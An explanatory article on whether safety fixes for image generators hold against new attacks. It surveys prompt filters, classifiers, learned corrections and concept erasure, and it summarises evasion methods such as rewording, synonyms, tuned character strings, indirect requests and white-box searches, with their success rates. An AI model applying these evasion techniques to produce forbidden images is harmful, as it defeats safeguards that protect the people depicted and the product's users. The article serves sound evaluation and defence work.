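# Do safety fixes for image generators hold against new attacks?

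## What is being patched, and what counts as a new attack?

An image generator, such as ChatGPT Images, Midjourney or Stable Diffusion, is a computer model, together with the filters around it, that makes pictures from a written prompt and sometimes from an uploaded image. OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026) reports 4 billion images a week for that company's products alone. Developers forbid some kinds of picture, typically sexual content, gore, hate symbols and faked images of real people. But users and testers keep finding adversarial prompts, which are prompts that get a generator to make a picture its rules forbid. Red-teaming is the organised search for such faults. When a developer learns of an adversarial prompt, it usually makes a change, called a patch, to stop the prompt from working.

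Whether a patch stops attacks found after it was made depends on what the developer changed, which may be one entry in a word list or the weights of the whole model. It also depends on what "new" means, since a known attack with a synonym swapped in and an untried trick are both new in some sense.

### One request, stage by stage

As a harmless example, suppose a developer has forbidden pictures of penguins and a user asks for a penguin on an ice floe.

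Prompt filters check the request first. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, the safety document for a recent version of its image generator, describes two of them. The first is a language model that checks the request against the company's policy and refuses it if they conflict. The second, which OpenAI calls a safety reasoning model, checks the text again along with any uploaded picture. It considers them together because an editing instruction that is harmless by itself can be harmful when applied to a particular photograph.

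How fast a developer can change this stage depends on how it built the filter. Adding "penguin" to a list of forbidden words takes minutes. Retraining a classifier, a model that has learnt from labelled examples to sort text into allowed and forbidden, takes longer. In *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), the announcement of two freely downloadable safety models, OpenAI says that classifiers are usually trained on thousands of hand-picked examples and must be retrained when the policy changes. The newer models work from a written policy supplied with each piece of content, so the developer changes the filter by editing a document. OpenAI uses an in-house version for image generation and says it can update policies there faster than it could retrain a classifier. However, safety reasoning took up as much as 16% of total compute in some launches, and OpenAI concedes that a classifier trained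 on tens of thousands of good examples can still be more accurate.

If the request passes, a language model may rewrite it before the image is generated. Some rewriting is meant to improve quality. The "thinking mode" in OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026), for example, uses a reasoning model and web search to develop a basic prompt into a finished picture. Rewriting can also serve as a safeguard. *Value-Aligned Prompt Moderation via Zero-Shot Agentic Rewriting for Safe Image Generation* (2025) describes a system that sends prompts it has classified as unsafe to a language model, with instructions written for that category of risk. The language model returns a harmless version that stays close to the original meaning, and the system uses it only if it passes another safety check. A developer can change these instructions quickly by editing the text, but the safeguard doesn't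 rewrite unsafe prompts that the classifier fails to flag.

Next the text encoder turns the prompt into numbers, and the image model draws a picture from them. Patches can change either step. Some research defences add a learnt safety signal to the encoder's numbers. Others steer the drawing process while it runs, or alter the image model's weights through further training, for instance so that it no longer draws a chosen thing (concept erasure). Zhang, Alfarra and colleagues (2026) point out in *DiSCO* that weight changes require access to the model's parameters and may need repeating as new failures appear. A company that rents somebody else's generator has no such access. A company that owns its model still has to run the training and then check that the model can still draw harmless pictures, so this is normally the slowest patch to a model already in use. Removing forbidden material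 from the training data is slower still, because it affects only models that the developer has yet to train.

The last stage is a check of the finished picture. OpenAI's monitor blocks output that breaks policy. The developer can update this check about as quickly as the prompt filter, since both use the same kinds of classifier and written policy. Its large advantage over every earlier stage is that the user's wording no longer matters much. It can recognize a penguin however the user asked for one, though a check that works on photographs may miss a penguin in silhouette.

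In OpenAI's own tests, the way attacks failed depended heavily on the type of content. The company tested Sunburst, one of the two models in ChatGPT Images 2.5, with prompts written to produce forbidden pictures. The safeguards blocked 89.1% of the attempts at sexual content, and another 10.4% ended in a harmless picture. For violence and gore, the safeguards blocked only 16.3% of the attempts, and another 83.1% ended in a harmless picture. A failed attack can therefore end in a refusal, a suppressed picture or a harmless picture, and a patch could shift attempts between these outcomes without changing how many forbidden pictures reach users.

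Stacking the stages helps most when their errors are unrelated. Suppose the prompt filter misses one forbidden request in ten and the picture check misses one forbidden picture in ten. One attempt in a hundred gets through if the misses are independent, but one in ten gets through if the same attacks defeat both.

### How a prompt becomes numbers

The survey *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) uses Stable Diffusion to explain how image generators work. Stable Diffusion is openly published, and most research attacks and defences run on it. Its text encoder comes from CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained on captioned pictures to turn captions and pictures into numbers, so that the numbers for a caption are close to those for the picture it describes and far from those for unrelated pictures.

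The drawing itself starts from random noise. At each step a second network estimates how much of the current image is noise and removes some of it. The network makes this estimate twice, once with the prompt's numbers and once without them, and then exaggerates the difference:

estimate used = estimate without prompt + α × (estimate with prompt − estimate without prompt), where α is greater than 1.

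The prompt influences the picture only through the numbers in that bracket. If two prompts have nearly the same numbers, they steer the image model in nearly the same way at every step, so it tends to draw similar things no matter how different the prompts look.

Researchers often measure closeness by the cosine of the angle between two lists of numbers: 1 means that they point in the same direction, 0 that they have nothing in common. Here is a toy encoder with three numbers per phrase. (Real encoders use hundreds, and the numbers carry no such convenient labels.)

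| Phrase | Bird | Ice | Book | Cosine with "penguin on ice" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penguin on ice | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.0 | 1.00 |
| Stout flightless seabird on a frozen shore | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.0 | 0.99 |
| Penguin paperback | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.9 | 0.08 |

A filter that blocks the word "penguin" will reject a harmless prompt for a Penguin paperback but allow a description of the seabird that avoids the word, which the image model will still draw as a penguin. A tiny change to a prompt's text can also make a large change in the numbers the model uses to represent it. The survey cites work in which adding five random characters to a prompt significantly altered the picture.

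Some newer generators are built differently. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) reports that the company embedded image generation in GPT-4o itself, so that the generator can use everything the language model has learnt. This probably means that more wordings can produce the same picture. A generator with general knowledge could draw a penguin from a riddle whose answer is "penguin", while a simpler text encoder might well turn the riddle into nonsense.

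A prompt can also produce a forbidden picture without naming or describing the forbidden subject. A request for an Antarctic beach in the nesting season, for example, may well produce penguins, because photographs of such beaches are full of them. Zhang, Alfarra and colleagues trace failures of this sort to the range of pictures the model has learnt to produce, which safeguards that work on the text, on the weights or during image generation cannot fully correct.

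*Adversarial Nibbler* (Quaye, Parrish and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes between explicitly and implicitly adversarial prompts in a public contest to find faults. An explicitly adversarial prompt asks for the forbidden thing more or less openly. An implicitly adversarial prompt looks harmless but still yields a harmful picture, and the person typing it may mean no harm. The contest's organisers listed several strategies, including visual synonyms (naming an innocent thing that looks like the forbidden one), coded language, and combinations of ideas that are safe separately but unsafe together.

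A text filter can catch words in an explicit prompt, but an implicit prompt may contain nothing objectionable, so preventing an unsafe image depends on the image model and the check of the finished picture. In their survey, Zhang and colleagues judged that defences as of mid-2024 were somewhat effective against prompts containing openly forbidden words and less successful against adversarial prompts without them.

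### Four degrees of novelty

Suppose the penguin developer knows of only one adversarial prompt, which describes the bird's build and colouring without naming it. That prompt is now a known attack, and the developer patches the generator against it. What might a user try next?

**Running the same prompt again** can give a different result, because a generator starts each picture from fresh noise and a rewriting stage may phrase the prompt differently each time. A forbidden picture that appeared once in twenty runs before the patch will probably not appear in the next run, even if the patch did nothing. In this test, "the fix generalises" means only that the fix holds over repeated runs.

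In a **reworded attack**, the user still describes something instead of naming it, but changes the text by writing "portly" for "stout", adding a typing error or recasting the whole sentence. The survey sorts such changes by size, into changes to characters, words or complete sentences. If the patch holds, it works against more than one exact prompt, and a claim that it generalises means that it covers this way of asking.

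An attack uses **a new strategy** if, for example, the user stops describing penguins and asks for an Antarctic beach, where the model may draw them anyway. A filter trained on a thousand descriptions of penguins has had no examples of this, so its score on reworded descriptions is very little help in predicting whether it will block the request. A patch that works against both strategies must act on something they share, such as the image model's ability to draw penguins or the final check's ability to recognise them.

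In an **adaptive attack**, the user works on the patched generator itself, notes which requests it refuses and what the others produce, and uses the results of each attempt to shape the next. Using this feedback makes the attack adaptive, whether the user rewords a request or tries a new strategy. The effort required depends heavily on access. The survey separates white-box attackers, who have the model's parameters and can compute which changes to a prompt will help, from black-box attackers, who have only its outputs. A claim that a fix generalises to adaptive attacks therefore means little without the number of attempts and the level of access. Suspending accounts limits how many attempts a persistent user gets, but it isn't a patch because it leaves the generator unchanged.

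These degrees are not strictly ordered by difficulty. An adaptive attacker who only swaps words may do worse than someone who tries a good new strategy once. The line between rewording and a new strategy is also partly a matter of judgement (translating the description into Finnish could count as either), so testers have to state where they drew it. Novelty is also relative to the developer, so a strategy published years ago is still new if the people who made the patch had never seen it.

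Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, give a more formal reason for keeping the claims apart. They work mainly with attacks on language models, but their argument also applies to image generators. A measured success rate estimates an underlying probability, which is defined only once the tester has fixed what counts as success, which harmful goals are in scope and under what conditions the attacker works. One such condition is whether the attacker developed the attack on the target system (a direct attack) or developed it on another system and then reused it on the target (a transfer attack). Replaying a file of old prompts against a newly patched generator is much closer to a transfer attack than to a direct one. A good result on that test is evidence that the patch stops the old prompts, but it doesn't show whether the same people could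 get past the patch after an afternoon with the new version.

### What a success rate counts

The attack success rate is the share of attack attempts that yield a forbidden picture, under a stated rule for counting attempts and judging pictures. Zhang and colleagues, who developed the DiSCO defence, use the simplest rule, generating one picture per prompt and judging it with NudeNet, an automatic nudity detector. OpenAI's equivalent for ChatGPT Images 2.5 is the share of test prompts that ended with an unsafe picture getting past every safeguard. This share was 1.09% for the Sunburst model and 1.64% for ChatGPT Images 2.0. OpenAI reports that the difference is not statistically significant and that the findings apply to a fixed set of adversarial prompts.

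Now let the attacker ask for several pictures. Suppose that each picture from a given prompt is forbidden with probability p, independently of the others. One picture is acceptable with probability 1 − p, and k pictures are all acceptable with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance of at least one forbidden picture in k is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^k.

With p = 0.05 and k = 3, this is 1 − 0.95³, or about 14.3%. The generator hasn't changed, but the rate is nearly triple the original 5% because the tester looked at three pictures instead of one. With twelve pictures, it reaches 46%. Twelve is realistic, since the Adversarial Nibbler interface showed participants up to twelve pictures for each prompt. Those pictures came from five different models, though, so no single p would apply to all of them.

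The effect is large enough to reverse a conclusion about a patch. Suppose a patch cuts p from 0.05 to 0.02, a 60% reduction. If the developer tested the old version with one picture per prompt and the new one with twelve, the rate would appear to rise from 5% to 21.5%. Chouldechova and colleagues liken this kind of mistake to comparing three-year survival on one treatment with two-year survival on another in a drug trial. They find such mistakes common in red-teaming studies.

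Independence is often a poor assumption. An average failure rate of 5% could mean that each of 100 prompts fails one time in twenty, or that five prompts fail every time and the other 95 never do. In the second case, the share of prompts that fail stays at 5% even with three pictures per prompt. Generators with these two patterns need different repairs. In an experiment on a language model with 100 harmful prompts, Chouldechova and colleagues turned up the setting that controls randomness. The average single-attempt success rate stayed mostly flat except at the highest values, but the chances of success for individual prompts became far more varied.

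Generating an image more than once can also make a defence look more effective than it is. DiSCO generates an image and, if NudeNet flags it, searches for words to add to the prompt that make the result safer, then generates another. Across the models and existing defences tested, this reduced the average attack success rate from 32.9% to 18.8%. But some of that drop would occur even if the prompt stayed the same, because a prompt that produces a flagged image half the time would do so twice in a row only a quarter of the time. The averages don't show how much of the drop came from the added words.

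The measured rate of forbidden pictures also depends on the judge. Suppose that 1% of pictures are truly forbidden, and that an automatic judge catches 90% of those but wrongly flags 3% of acceptable ones. The measured rate will be about 3.9%, and most of the flagged pictures will be false alarms. Once forbidden pictures are this rare, a better patch barely changes the measured rate.

A developer can bring the success rate down to zero by refusing every request, so the rate needs to be read alongside a measure of over-refusal, which means blocking or spoiling harmless requests. The penguin developer over-refuses by blocking the paperback, and would do so more often by trying to catch every description of a stout black-and-white animal. Implicitly adversarial prompts make the problem worse because, by definition, they read like prompts that innocent people write. At 4 billion pictures a week,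 wrongly blocking one in a hundred would mean blocking about 40 million.

Spoiling is harder to notice than blocking, since the user still gets a picture. For example, erasing penguins from the weights might make the model worse at drawing puffins. Zhang and colleagues tested for this damage by applying DiSCO to 100 harmless captions and scoring how well each picture still matched its caption. If a patch halves the attack success rate but doubles the number of harmless requests refused, the developer may only have made the same filter stricter, rather than better at recognising attacks.

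## Do prompt filters built from known attacks stop reworded ones?

Developers often start by adjusting the prompt filter to block prompts similar to those that got through. Whether this stops a reworded attack depends on what the filter treats as similar.

### Word lists

A word list blocks any prompt that contains a forbidden string of letters. It generalises in one narrow sense, since it catches listed words in new sentences. If "penguin" is on the list, the filter blocks both "a penguin on an ice floe" and "a penguin in a bathtub". But it misses every synonym, misspelling and description that the developer hasn't added.

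In *Latent Guard*, Liu, Khakzar and colleagues (2024) measured how much rewording weakens prompt filters. They had a language model write prompts around 723 harmful concepts, with a harmless counterpart for each prompt. They then reworded the harmful prompts in two ways, replacing the concept either with a synonym or with a string of characters that a computer search had tuned until the text encoder gave it nearly the same numbers as the original. A word list sorted 80.5% of prompts correctly when the harmful ones named the concept, but only 54.9% when they used synonyms and 58.7% when they used the tuned strings. The last two results are not much better than the 50% expected from guessing, since half of the test prompts were harmless.

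Latent Guard, a filter built by Liu and colleagues, still checks prompts against a list, but it compares meanings instead of letters. A small network on top of the generator's text encoder takes the encodings of the prompt and one listed concept. It gives more weight to the parts of the prompt that relate to the concept, then measures the cosine similarity between the two. The filter blocks the prompt if its similarity to any listed concept exceeds a set threshold. Liu and colleagues trained the network to place each concept close to harmful prompts that contained it and far from their harmless counterparts.

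On the same three tests, Latent Guard classified 86.8%, 82.8% and 82.9% of prompts correctly. Rewording lowered its accuracy by about four percentage points, compared with more than twenty for the word list.

Training on the harmless counterparts mattered a great deal. Liu and colleagues also measured how often the filter ranks a harmful prompt as more suspicious than a harmless one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Without the counterparts in training, the score on synonyms fell from 0.914 to 0.607. A filter trained only on the attacks a developer has collected will probably miss many reworded ones.

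This design is attractive for patching because a developer can add a concept without retraining. Liu and colleagues kept 145 concepts out of training and added them to the list only for the test. Accuracy barely changed (86.7% for named concepts, 82.4% for synonyms, 81.9% for tuned strings). So the penguin developer could add "penguin" to the list and cover "stout flightless seabird" with little or no extra work.

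Although Latent Guard makes each entry on a list cover more prompts, it does little about concepts that nobody thought to list. When Liu and colleagues cut the list for those 145 concepts to a tenth of its length, accuracy dropped to 62.0% on named concepts and 57.1% on tuned strings. They also tested Latent Guard on two collections of prompts from other researchers, where it sorted 79.4% and 70.1% correctly. Those figures are slightly generous because the team set the threshold separately for each collection, which a developer can't do for attacks that haven't appeared yet.

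### Classifiers trained on labelled prompts

A classifier learns a boundary between harmful and harmless prompts instead of using a list. It can recognise a prompt it has never seen, whatever words the prompt contains, if the prompt falls on the harmful side. It will miss prompts that fall among the harmless examples, as implicitly adversarial prompts are likely to do.

*SafeGuider* (Qi, Tang and colleagues, 2025) reports one of the better held-out tests, meaning tests on attacks that the developers didn't use to build the filter. CLIP's text encoder adds a marker to the end of every prompt, and the 768 numbers it produces for that marker summarize the whole text. The filter is a three-layer network that turns those numbers into a safety score. Qi and colleagues trained it on about 80% of a collection of 9,275 harmless picture captions, 8,585 attacks that replace explicit words with milder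 ones, and 2,000 attacks that insert odd-looking strings of symbols.

The held-out test used attack collections from other research groups. I2P is a set of prompts gathered from online communities, SneakyPrompt substitutes words automatically, and P4D uses computed strings of symbols. The table gives the share of sexual prompts that each filter missed and the share of harmless photo captions that it blocked.

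| Filter | Missed, I2P | Missed, SneakyPrompt | Missed, P4D | Harmless captions blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Moderation | 91.0% | 33.0% | 70.2% | 1.0% |
| Amazon Comprehend | 85.0% | 24.0% | 63.0% | 1.25% |
| Microsoft Azure Content Moderator | 82.0% | 19.0% | 35.3% | 0.15% |
| NSFW Text Classifier | 25.0% | 6.7% | 14.7% | 35.1% |
| GuardT2I | 25.5% | 6.5% | 11.0% | 47.7% |
| SafeGuider's classifier | 5.5% | 2.8% | 0.5% | 0.15% |

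The three commercial services moderate text in general, so these figures don't measure how often the filters around a current product such as ChatGPT Images miss harmful prompts. NSFW Text Classifier and GuardT2I are openly available.

SafeGuider's results are very good, but there are a few reasons to be cautious about them. Its classifier was trained on word substitution and symbol strings, and every held-out collection uses one or the other. P4D computes its strings by a different procedure from the one used for the training examples, which makes it a harder test than swapping synonyms, but it still isn't a new strategy like the request for an Antarctic beach.

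It is also unclear how much of the separation reflects harm. The harmless training examples were mostly plain photo captions, while many prompts from online communities include artists' names and style tags. A classifier could do well partly by detecting this difference in style. Qi and colleagues did include some difficult harmless examples, such as a medical training scene with gunshot wounds, which helps a bit. But they counted every I2P prompt as unsafe. When Liu and colleagues ran the I2P prompts through Stable Diffusion 1.5 with no safeguards, automatic checkers flagged only 36.5% of the pictures, so some of the prompts SafeGuider is credited with stopping would have produced nothing objectionable.

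When its classifier flags a prompt, SafeGuider by default removes words until the safety score is high enough, keeping the rest of the meaning, and then generates a picture instead of refusing. On the sexual prompts in I2P, this removed 83.3% of the nudity that a detector had found in the original pictures. That is weaker protection than the 5.5% miss rate would suggest. A developer who refused flagged prompts would get better safety but a worse user experience. In *PromptSafe*, Jing, Yang and colleagues (2025) compared SafeGuider with their own defence and found that 8.33% of harmful prompts still produced unsafe pictures with SafeGuider, compared with 38.19% for the unprotected model.

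Qi and colleagues also tried an adaptive attack in which the attacker had full knowledge of the classifier and the image model. Starting from the P4D prompts, they searched by computer for changes that would both evade the classifier and keep the picture harmful. This raised the success rate from 0.46% to at most 1.84%. When they searched only for changes that evaded the classifier, 7.34% of prompts got past it, but just 13.33% of those still produced a harmful picture, for an overall success rate of 0.98%.

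Their explanation is sensible. The classifier and the image model use the same encoder, so removing the harmful meaning from the encoder's output tends to remove it from the picture. But the search began with the kind of attack the classifier already handled almost perfectly. An attacker who started from I2P's ordinary English, where the miss rate was twelve times higher, might have got further.

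### A learned correction to the prompt's numbers

PromptSafe lets the prompt through but adds a soft prompt, a short list of numbers that Jing and colleagues train to steer image generation towards a harmless version of the request. After the encoder turns the user's text into numbers, the system places the soft prompt in front of them. The numbers in the soft prompt don't correspond to any words, so no user could type them.

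The training set is small, with 572 pairs of harmful and safe prompts. To build it, Jing and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite harmful prompts in four categories (sexual, violent, political and disturbing) as safe prompts with similar meanings. They kept a pair only if the two texts were similar enough by CLIP score and the image generated from the rewritten prompt passed a safety check.

In penguin terms, a pair might be "a penguin on an ice floe" and "a seal on an ice floe". At a given step of the drawing process, the image model estimates the noise for the penguin prompt, for the seal prompt, and for the penguin prompt with the correction in front. Training adjusts the correction to reduce

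max(0, d(corrected penguin, seal) − d(corrected penguin, penguin) + M),

where d is the squared distance between two noise estimates and M is a fixed margin. The expression reaches zero once the corrected penguin prompt steers the model closer to the seal than to the original penguin by at least M. Training also penalises any change that the correction makes to the seal prompt, because the harmless request ought to come out as before.

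The results depend heavily on the weight given to each of these two aims. With 10% of the weight on suppressing harm, 66.5% of the sexual test prompts still produced unsafe pictures. With 80%, only 1.0% did, but the score for how well harmless pictures matched their captions fell from 26.33 to 20.34. Jing and colleagues reduce the trade-off with a gate, a classifier that gives each prompt a toxicity score between 0 and 1. The system multiplies the correction by that score, so a prompt that looks harmless gets almost no correction.

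They report the following shares of unsafe pictures on Stable Diffusion 1.4.

| Test prompts | What was new | Without PromptSafe | With PromptSafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four training categories | Nothing in subject | 38.19% | 2.36% |
| Five other I2P categories | Subject | 14.5% | 2.0% |
| MMA | Form of the attack | 88.0% | 1.5% |

The five excluded categories were self-harm, shocking content, hate, harassment and illegal activity. MMA is a set of sexual prompts that contain computed strings. Jing and colleagues also disguised 200 harmful prompts with two published attack methods. The unsafe rate fell from 13.75% to 1.25% for one method and from 8.40% to 0.42% for the other.

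This is real generalisation from 572 examples, but neither test covers an attacker who asks in an unanticipated way for a picture in an unanticipated category. The I2P test uses new subjects with an ordinary way of asking, and the MMA test uses a new way of asking for a subject from training. Some of the excluded categories are also similar to the training ones ("shocking" and "disturbing" must overlap a good deal), and only 14.5% of pictures were unsafe to begin with, so there was less to suppress.

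Jing and colleagues' adaptive attacks did more damage. Interfering with the training of the correction raised the unsafe rate of one version of PromptSafe from 6.25% to 9.13%. Disturbing the numbers that enter the gate raised it to 11.00%, because the gate then detected only 69.63% of malicious prompts instead of 99.13%. Harmless pictures also got worse, since the gate applied the correction where it wasn't needed. Both attacks need access to the system's internals, which a paying customer doesn't have. But neither involves a person trying one wording after another, so 11.00% is not an upper limit on what a patient user could achieve.

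A correction made for one model may also work less well on another. The one trained for Stable Diffusion 1.4 still worked without retraining on version 1.5, which has the same text encoder. It was less effective on Stable Diffusion 2 and SDXL, which have different encoders, although it still cut the unsafe rate for sexual prompts on SDXL by more than 18%. Training a separate correction for each model lowered the unsafe rates on all four versions of Stable Diffusion that Jing and colleagues tested. The extra work is manageable, since preparing the text pairs took 12 seconds, compared with 1,400 seconds for a similar defence that trains on edited pictures.

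DiSCO, the defence from Zhang and colleagues that adds words to a prompt after a detector flags its first picture, did less well in a held-out test. It chooses the words by comparing trial pictures with 25 safe and 25 unsafe examples, all made from I2P prompts. The attack success rate on Stable Diffusion 1.4 fell from 63.5% to 30.4% on SneakyPrompt's prompts, which were not used to choose those examples, and from 63.0% to 45.8% on captions of real explicit photographs.

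Zhang and colleagues also tested how much the choice of words matters. Among 340 prompts whose first picture had been flagged, adding random words left 73.2% of the new pictures unsafe, and adding DiSCO's chosen words left 63.1%. So roughly three quarters of the improvement came from generating a new picture with any extra words. NudeNet both triggers the repair and scores the result, so unsafe pictures it misses count as safe before and after.

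### Do filters that work on meaning generalise better?

Defenders reasonably argue that rewording a prompt defeats a filter that compares letters but should not defeat one that compares meanings. The evidence mostly supports this for reworded attacks. Rewording lowered Latent Guard's score by a few points, while the word list lost nearly all of its score. SafeGuider and PromptSafe also still performed well on prompts their developers had held out. The evidence is a little weaker, but still good, for attacks that compute a new kind of symbol string.

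There is much less evidence that these filters stop new strategies. In the tests above, the prompt's numerical representation usually still contains the forbidden content, even when the wording hides it. The Antarctic beach prompt may produce penguins without any forbidden content in its representation, so Qi and colleagues' argument that evading the filter also ruins the attack doesn't apply there. SafeGuider's classifier did worst on the I2P collection, which includes some innocently worded prompts.

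The filters around commercial generators have failed on indirect requests. Help Net Security reported in January 2026, in *How AI image tools can be tricked into making political propaganda*, that the safeguards around OpenAI's gpt-image-1 blocked all 240 of researchers' politically sensitive prompts in plain English. Indirect versions passed in up to 86% of cases on one interface.

A developer who tested only the plain prompts would have recorded a perfect score. The result shows that filters in public use can be excellent at blocking obviously worded requests yet often miss the same requests when they are reworded. It doesn't refute the claims made for SafeGuider or PromptSafe, because nobody has shown that the safeguards tested resemble either one.

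Most of these tests ran on Stable Diffusion 1.4, a 2022 generator with a fairly simple text encoder. Qi and colleagues tried the newer FLUX.1, retraining the classifier for one of its two encoders, and it missed 6.44% of I2P's sexual prompts. That is encouraging, but FLUX.1 still falls far short of a generator that can draw on all the knowledge in a large language model.

### The cost of a broader filter

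A developer can always catch more unseen wordings by lowering the similarity threshold for blocking, but this can also block harmless prompts. If the toy encoder from the previous section gives "Antarctic beach in nesting season" the numbers 0.3 for bird, 0.9 for ice and 0 for book, its cosine with "penguin on ice" is 0.87. If it gives the harmless prompt "gull on an iceberg" 0.6, 0.9 and 0, the cosine is 0.97. Any threshold low enough to block the beach prompt will therefore also block the gull prompt. To avoid this, the developer needs a filter that measures something other than closeness to the known attack.

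The filters that Qi and colleagues compared show a similar trade-off between catching harmful prompts and allowing harmless ones. The commercial services allowed nearly all harmless captions but missed most of the I2P prompts. GuardT2I missed only about a quarter of those prompts, but it blocked nearly half of the harmless captions from COCO, a standard collection of photo descriptions, and 72.8% of a second set. SafeGuider's classifier appears to avoid the trade-off, wrongly flagging 0.15% of the COCO captions and 0.70% of the second set.

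When attacks are rare, even a filter with a small false-alarm rate can flag more harmless requests than attacks. Suppose that one prompt in a thousand is adversarial and that the rates for I2P's sexual prompts and the COCO captions apply. Out of a million prompts, SafeGuider's classifier would stop 945 of the 1,000 attacks and flag about 1,500 harmless requests. GuardT2I would stop 745 attacks and block about 476,000 harmless requests. No company could run a popular product that blocked nearly half of all harmless requests. A very low miss rate is therefore not enough to show that a filter would work for a public service without a measured false-alarm rate.

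Photo captions are also an easy test of over-refusal, since no reasonable filter would block "A woman walking on the pavement". Filters are more likely to block harmless requests that sound harmful, such as a battle scene for a history lesson or a diagram for a medical course. *OVERT* (2025) is a benchmark for this problem, with 4,600 harmless prompts written to resemble risky ones in nine categories, plus 1,785 unsafe prompts. A filter that wrongly blocks 0.15% of captions could block a far larger share of OVERT's harmless prompts.

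The researchers who tested gpt-image-1 had the same problem when they tried to fix it. Help Net Security reports that a mild countermeasure cut the success rate of the indirect prompts to between 14% and 18%. A strict instruction to the system stopped all of them, but it also blocked ordinary political requests and in some cases rejected every harmless prompt the researchers tried.

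## Does retraining a generator against known attacks protect it from others?

A prompt filter leaves the image model able to draw penguins. Concept erasure changes the model's weights so that it no longer draws them. If this worked perfectly, the developer wouldn't have to predict how people might ask for penguins. A request for an Antarctic beach would produce a beach without penguins, and indirect requests that nobody has thought of yet wouldn't produce them either.

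### The first methods erased words more than pictures

Much of the research builds on a 2023 method called ESD (erased stable diffusion), which reverses the step that normally exaggerates the prompt's influence on the picture. ESD trains a copy of the model so that, when the prompt is "penguin", its noise estimate matches

estimate without prompt − η × (estimate with "penguin" − estimate without prompt).

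The original model supplies the estimates in this formula. Because of the minus sign, the word "penguin" now pushes the picture away from penguins, and the positive number η sets how strong that push is. The method needs no training pictures, only a short description of the thing to erase.

This training covers only the words the developer chose. The model learns a new response to the numbers that represent "penguin", but it isn't trained to change its response to other numbers that also used to produce penguins.

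*Defensive Unlearning with Adversarial Training for Robust Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes how Minh Pham and colleagues used textual inversion, which searches for a list of numbers that acts like a new word for the erased concept. Searches of this kind brought back content that developers had erased from Stable Diffusion. The models could evidently still draw that content if they received the right input, although customers of a public service could not type such a "word".

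Later attacks did the same with text. In *R.A.C.E*, Kim, Min and Yang (2024) tested a model from which ESD had erased nudity. Ordinary prompts from the I2P collection still produced nudity 14% of the time, and UnlearnDiffAtk, a white-box attack, raised the rate to 80%.

### Training against the worst prompt a search can find

Adversarial training is meant to fix this by attacking the model while it trains. The idea comes from work on image classifiers, and Zhang and colleagues adapted it to concept erasure in AdvUnlearn. An inner step searches for the change to the prompt that best revives the erased concept, and an outer step updates the weights so that the changed prompt stops working. The cycle repeats because the updated model may have a different weak point. Because the attacks are automated, training can include many more rounds than people could manage by attacking and retraining by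 hand.

The objective has two levels:

choose θ to minimise E(θ, w) + γ × R(θ),

where w is the prompt a that minimises A(θ, a), among all prompts that differ from c in at most k tokens.

The three quantities are averages over many noisy pictures and stages of drawing:

A(θ, a) = average of ‖n_θ(x, a) − n₀(x, c)‖²

E(θ, w) = average of ‖n_θ(x, w) − [n₀(x) − η(n₀(x, w) − n₀(x))]‖²

R(θ) = average of ‖n_θ(x, r) − n₀(x, r)‖²

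| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| θ | The weights that training may change |
| c | The prompt that names the forbidden concept |
| a | An altered version of c that the search is trying out |
| w | The altered version that works best against the current weights |
| k | The largest number of tokens (words or pieces of words) the search may change |
| x | A partly drawn picture that still contains noise |
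| n_θ(x, a) | The noise estimate from the model in training, given picture x and prompt a |
| n₀(x, a), n₀(x) | The original model's noise estimates, with and without a prompt |
| r | A harmless prompt whose pictures should stay the same |
| η | The strength of the push away from the concept |
| γ | The weight given to preserving harmless pictures |

A is small when the model being trained responds to the altered prompt as the original model responded to "penguin", which means the altered prompt has restored the penguin. E is the ESD rule applied to the worst prompt found so far. R measures how much the model's response to harmless prompts has changed.

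The search places a short fragment in front of the prompt and adjusts the fragment's numbers in 30 small steps, rather than trying real words. The outer step runs 1,000 times. For the harmless prompts, Zhang and colleagues used 243 phrases of the form "a photo of a [thing]", after a language model had removed any related to the forbidden concept.

They needed the third term because the first version made the model's images worse. They measured image quality with the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares a large set of generated pictures with a set of real ones; lower is better. The original model scored 16.7. ESD alone scored 18.2, and UnlearnDiffAtk succeeded against it 73.2% of the time. Adding the inner attack cut that success rate to 43.5% but raised the FID to 26.5. The term for harmless prompts lowered the FID to 19.9, but it also removed most of the protection the inner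 attack had added, raising the success rate to 64.8%.

Those versions all changed the network that draws the picture. Training the text encoder instead gave better results. The attack success rate fell to 21.1%, and the FID was 19.3. The encoder also has fewer weights, so training settles faster, and a repaired encoder can be used directly in other generators that use the same kind. Earlier research had also found that the encoder controls much of a picture's content.

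Choosing the encoder wasn't enough by itself, though. Plain ESD on the text encoder cut the attack success rate to 3.5%, the lowest of all, but largely because the model could no longer generate images properly, as its FID of 59.1 shows.

The repaired encoder transferred to other models with mixed results. Without further training, it cut the attack success rate from 95.7% to 16.2% on Stable Diffusion 1.5, which is nearly the same as the original model. The drop was smaller on two customised generators, from 83.1% to 43.0% on Protogen and from 90.1% to 61.3% on DreamShaper.

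All typed prompts go through the text encoder, so it is a sensible place to stop text-based attacks. But changing only the encoder leaves the drawing network as it was, including everything it has learnt about penguins.

### A cheaper search

Adversarial training is slow because every update needs a new attack. 1,000 rounds of AdvUnlearn take about 22 hours at the reported 79 seconds per round on one graphics processor. A version with a single attack step per round would take about three and a half hours, but UnlearnDiffAtk succeeded against it 28.9% of the time.

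RACE, the method from Kim and colleagues, saves time by attacking at only one stage of the drawing process. It relies on an earlier finding that an image generator can also work as a classifier. Given a noisy picture of a penguin, the model estimates the noise best when its prompt is "penguin", and one stage of drawing is often enough to see the difference. The RACE attack therefore takes a picture of the erased concept and looks for a small shift δ in the numbers for "penguin" that minimises

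‖true noise − n_θ(x, c + δ)‖²,

where c now stands for the encoded prompt and no number may move by more than 0.1. If the estimate becomes accurate, the model has started treating the shifted numbers as "penguin" again. The outer step then trains the drawing network to respond to c + δ as ESD would have it respond to c. The result is a model that has lost the concept and a small region around it.

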